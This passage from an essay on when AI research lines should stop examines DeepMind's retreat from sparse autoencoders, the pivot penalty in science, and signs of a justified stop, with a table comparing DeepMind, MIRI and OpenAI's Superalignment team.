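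*Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* (Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues, 2026) provides the most damaging later evidence. Nobody knows the true features of a real language model, so the researchers tested autoencoders on artificial data whose features they had chosen. The autoencoders recovered only 9% of those features. Real models may be easier or harder than this data, but the result makes it less likely that DeepMind stopped just before the method would have worked.

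By the definition used here, the line of research survived even though one of its largest teams, at DeepMind, moved on. That seems a good outcome, because the people who still expected results could continue, and the DeepMind team, which no longer expected a breakthrough, could try something else.

### Who made the decision

The DeepMind team says it made this choice itself. In *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability*, it denies that it was trying to prove its usefulness to Google and says it has a lot of autonomy to pursue long-term impact as it thinks best. It also points out that people outside AI companies had already argued for a similar approach. The researchers are describing their own employer, but their published experiments make the account more credible because readers can use them to judge the team's reasons without knowing anything about Google's management.

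The model of Aghion and colleagues suggests that such freedom may not last. In one version, a manager has to put effort into learning enough about a project to overrule the scientist. The manager makes more effort as success becomes more valuable, so a firm interferes more as the research gets closer to a payoff. If interpretability tools become essential for monitoring AI products, executives at Google and other companies will have a stronger reason to decide what interpretability teams do.

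The team now applies a strict rule to its own exploratory projects. A researcher can follow their curiosity for a fixed period, ideally two weeks, and then has to find a practical task to test what they have learned. If there are no signs of progress, they drop the idea. The team advises against extending the period more than once.

Whether it is wise to drop every idea that doesn't look promising after two weeks depends on how soon good ideas show promise. In an invented example, 10 of 100 ideas would eventually work. If 8 of those 10 look promising after two weeks, along with 18 of the other 90, the rule removes 72 dead ends and loses only 2 good ideas. But if only 2 of the 10 good ideas look promising that early, which is quite possible for work in mathematical theory, the rule discards the other 8.

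The team accepts that projects such as designing new kinds of network need longer periods, and says its members disagree about how much undirected research to do. A commenter objected that this thinking steers people away from important discoveries, since neither Newton nor Darwin could have predicted how their theories would change the world. A 2026 forum post, *the pragmatic interpretability trap*, similarly argues that if people judge interpretability by whether it beats methods that ignore a model's internals, only work that passes that test will survive, even if other work explained more.

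These objections are stronger against the rule than against the decision on autoencoders, which the team made after more than a year of work. They would also matter more if every large team adopted the rule. Anthropic's interpretability team has since also moved towards research with quicker benefits, so a researcher with a slow idea may have to look to a university or an independent grant.

### The cost of changing subject

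Stopping also has a cost if the researchers then have to learn a new subject. Hill and colleagues (2025), in *The pivot penalty in research*, published in Nature, measured this cost in millions of papers and patents. For papers, they compared the journals that a new paper cites with those that its author's earlier work cited. If $a$ and $b$ are lists of how often the old and new work cite each journal, the size of the pivot is

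$$1 - \frac{a \cdot b}{\lVert a \rVert\,\lVert b \rVert}.$$

The size of a pivot is 0 if a researcher's new paper cites the same journals in the same proportions as their earlier work, and 1 if it cites none of those journals. A researcher who used to cite two journals equally, and now cites one of them and a third equally, has made a pivot of 0.5.

Among papers closest to their authors' earlier work, 7.4% reached the most-cited 5% for their field and year, compared with 2.2% of those furthest from it. This gap has grown over the past five decades. It also appears when an outside event prompts researchers to change direction, such as the COVID-19 pandemic or the retraction of a paper they had relied on. That makes it less likely that the gap exists simply because weaker researchers change direction more often.

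In *Evaluation 1 of "Adaptability and the Pivot Penalty in Science and Technology"* (2025), an anonymous reviewer of an earlier version of the paper praised the data but thought the study explored the benefits of pivoting too little. The reviewer also questioned the use of journals instead of fields and suggested that the timing of rewards might explain part of the result.

Taken at face value, the figures mean that a researcher who makes the longest kind of move has about 30% of the usual chance of a highly cited paper. On that measure alone, such a move would make sense only if the old subject's prospects had fallen by more than 70%. But citations don't show whether the new problem is more important, which is often why researchers move. The study also can't show how researchers would have done if they had stayed with an idea that had already failed. The Howard Hughes investigators are a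 partial counterexample, since they moved further from their earlier subjects than the prize winners did and still produced more highly cited papers.

How far researchers move from their previous work matters more than whether they move at all. DeepMind's researchers switched from one way of studying a model's internals to others, and they advise colleagues to choose problems where experience with model internals gives them an advantage. MIRI made a much larger change, from mathematics to persuading governments, and its agent foundations researchers left instead of making it.

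### Signs of a justified stop

Outsiders can rarely judge whether a line of research should have ended, but they can look for signs that someone made the decision carefully. The most useful sign is that the team or its employer said, before stopping, what result would count as failure. Another is that the team published its results, so that others can check the reasoning and avoid repeating the work. A third is that the team passed on its code, data and open problems, so that anyone who disagrees with the decision can continue.

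DeepMind's decision does well by these standards. The team had a definite prediction and compared the method with a simple alternative, though it didn't say in advance what result would count as success. It published the numbers and said what might change its mind. Lieberum, Rajamanoharan and colleagues (2024) had already done most of the handover by releasing Gemma Scope, a large collection of trained autoencoders for Google's open Gemma 2 models. They released it because few people outside industry could afford to train their own.

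| Work that ended or lost priority | Stated test | Published result | Handover |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sparse autoencoders at DeepMind | A prediction, but no pass mark | Yes, with numbers | Trained autoencoders and suggestions for further work |
| MIRI's private programme from 2017 | None made public | That it had largely failed, but not why | None |
| MIRI's agent foundations team | None | Its leaders' reasons, but no test of the theory | Earlier papers, but no new home |
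| OpenAI's Superalignment team | A four-year deadline, which it never reached | Papers, but no verdict on the programme | Code and outside grants, but no named successor |

An employer can have a good reason to stop without meeting any of these standards. No experiment on agent foundations, for example, could have settled whether MIRI's leaders were right that time was short. Handing the work over might still have helped, since other people expected to have more time.

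The signs are also easier to provide in some settings than in others. A professor can let a subject fade without announcing a decision, and a lone grantee may have nobody to take over the notes. A test is hardest to state for theoretical work, because even the researchers may not know what failure would look like. ARC has tried to state one by describing what would count as a serious warning and how soon it might appear. If ARC drops its work on heuristic arguments next year, outsiders can compare its reasons with what it said beforehand.
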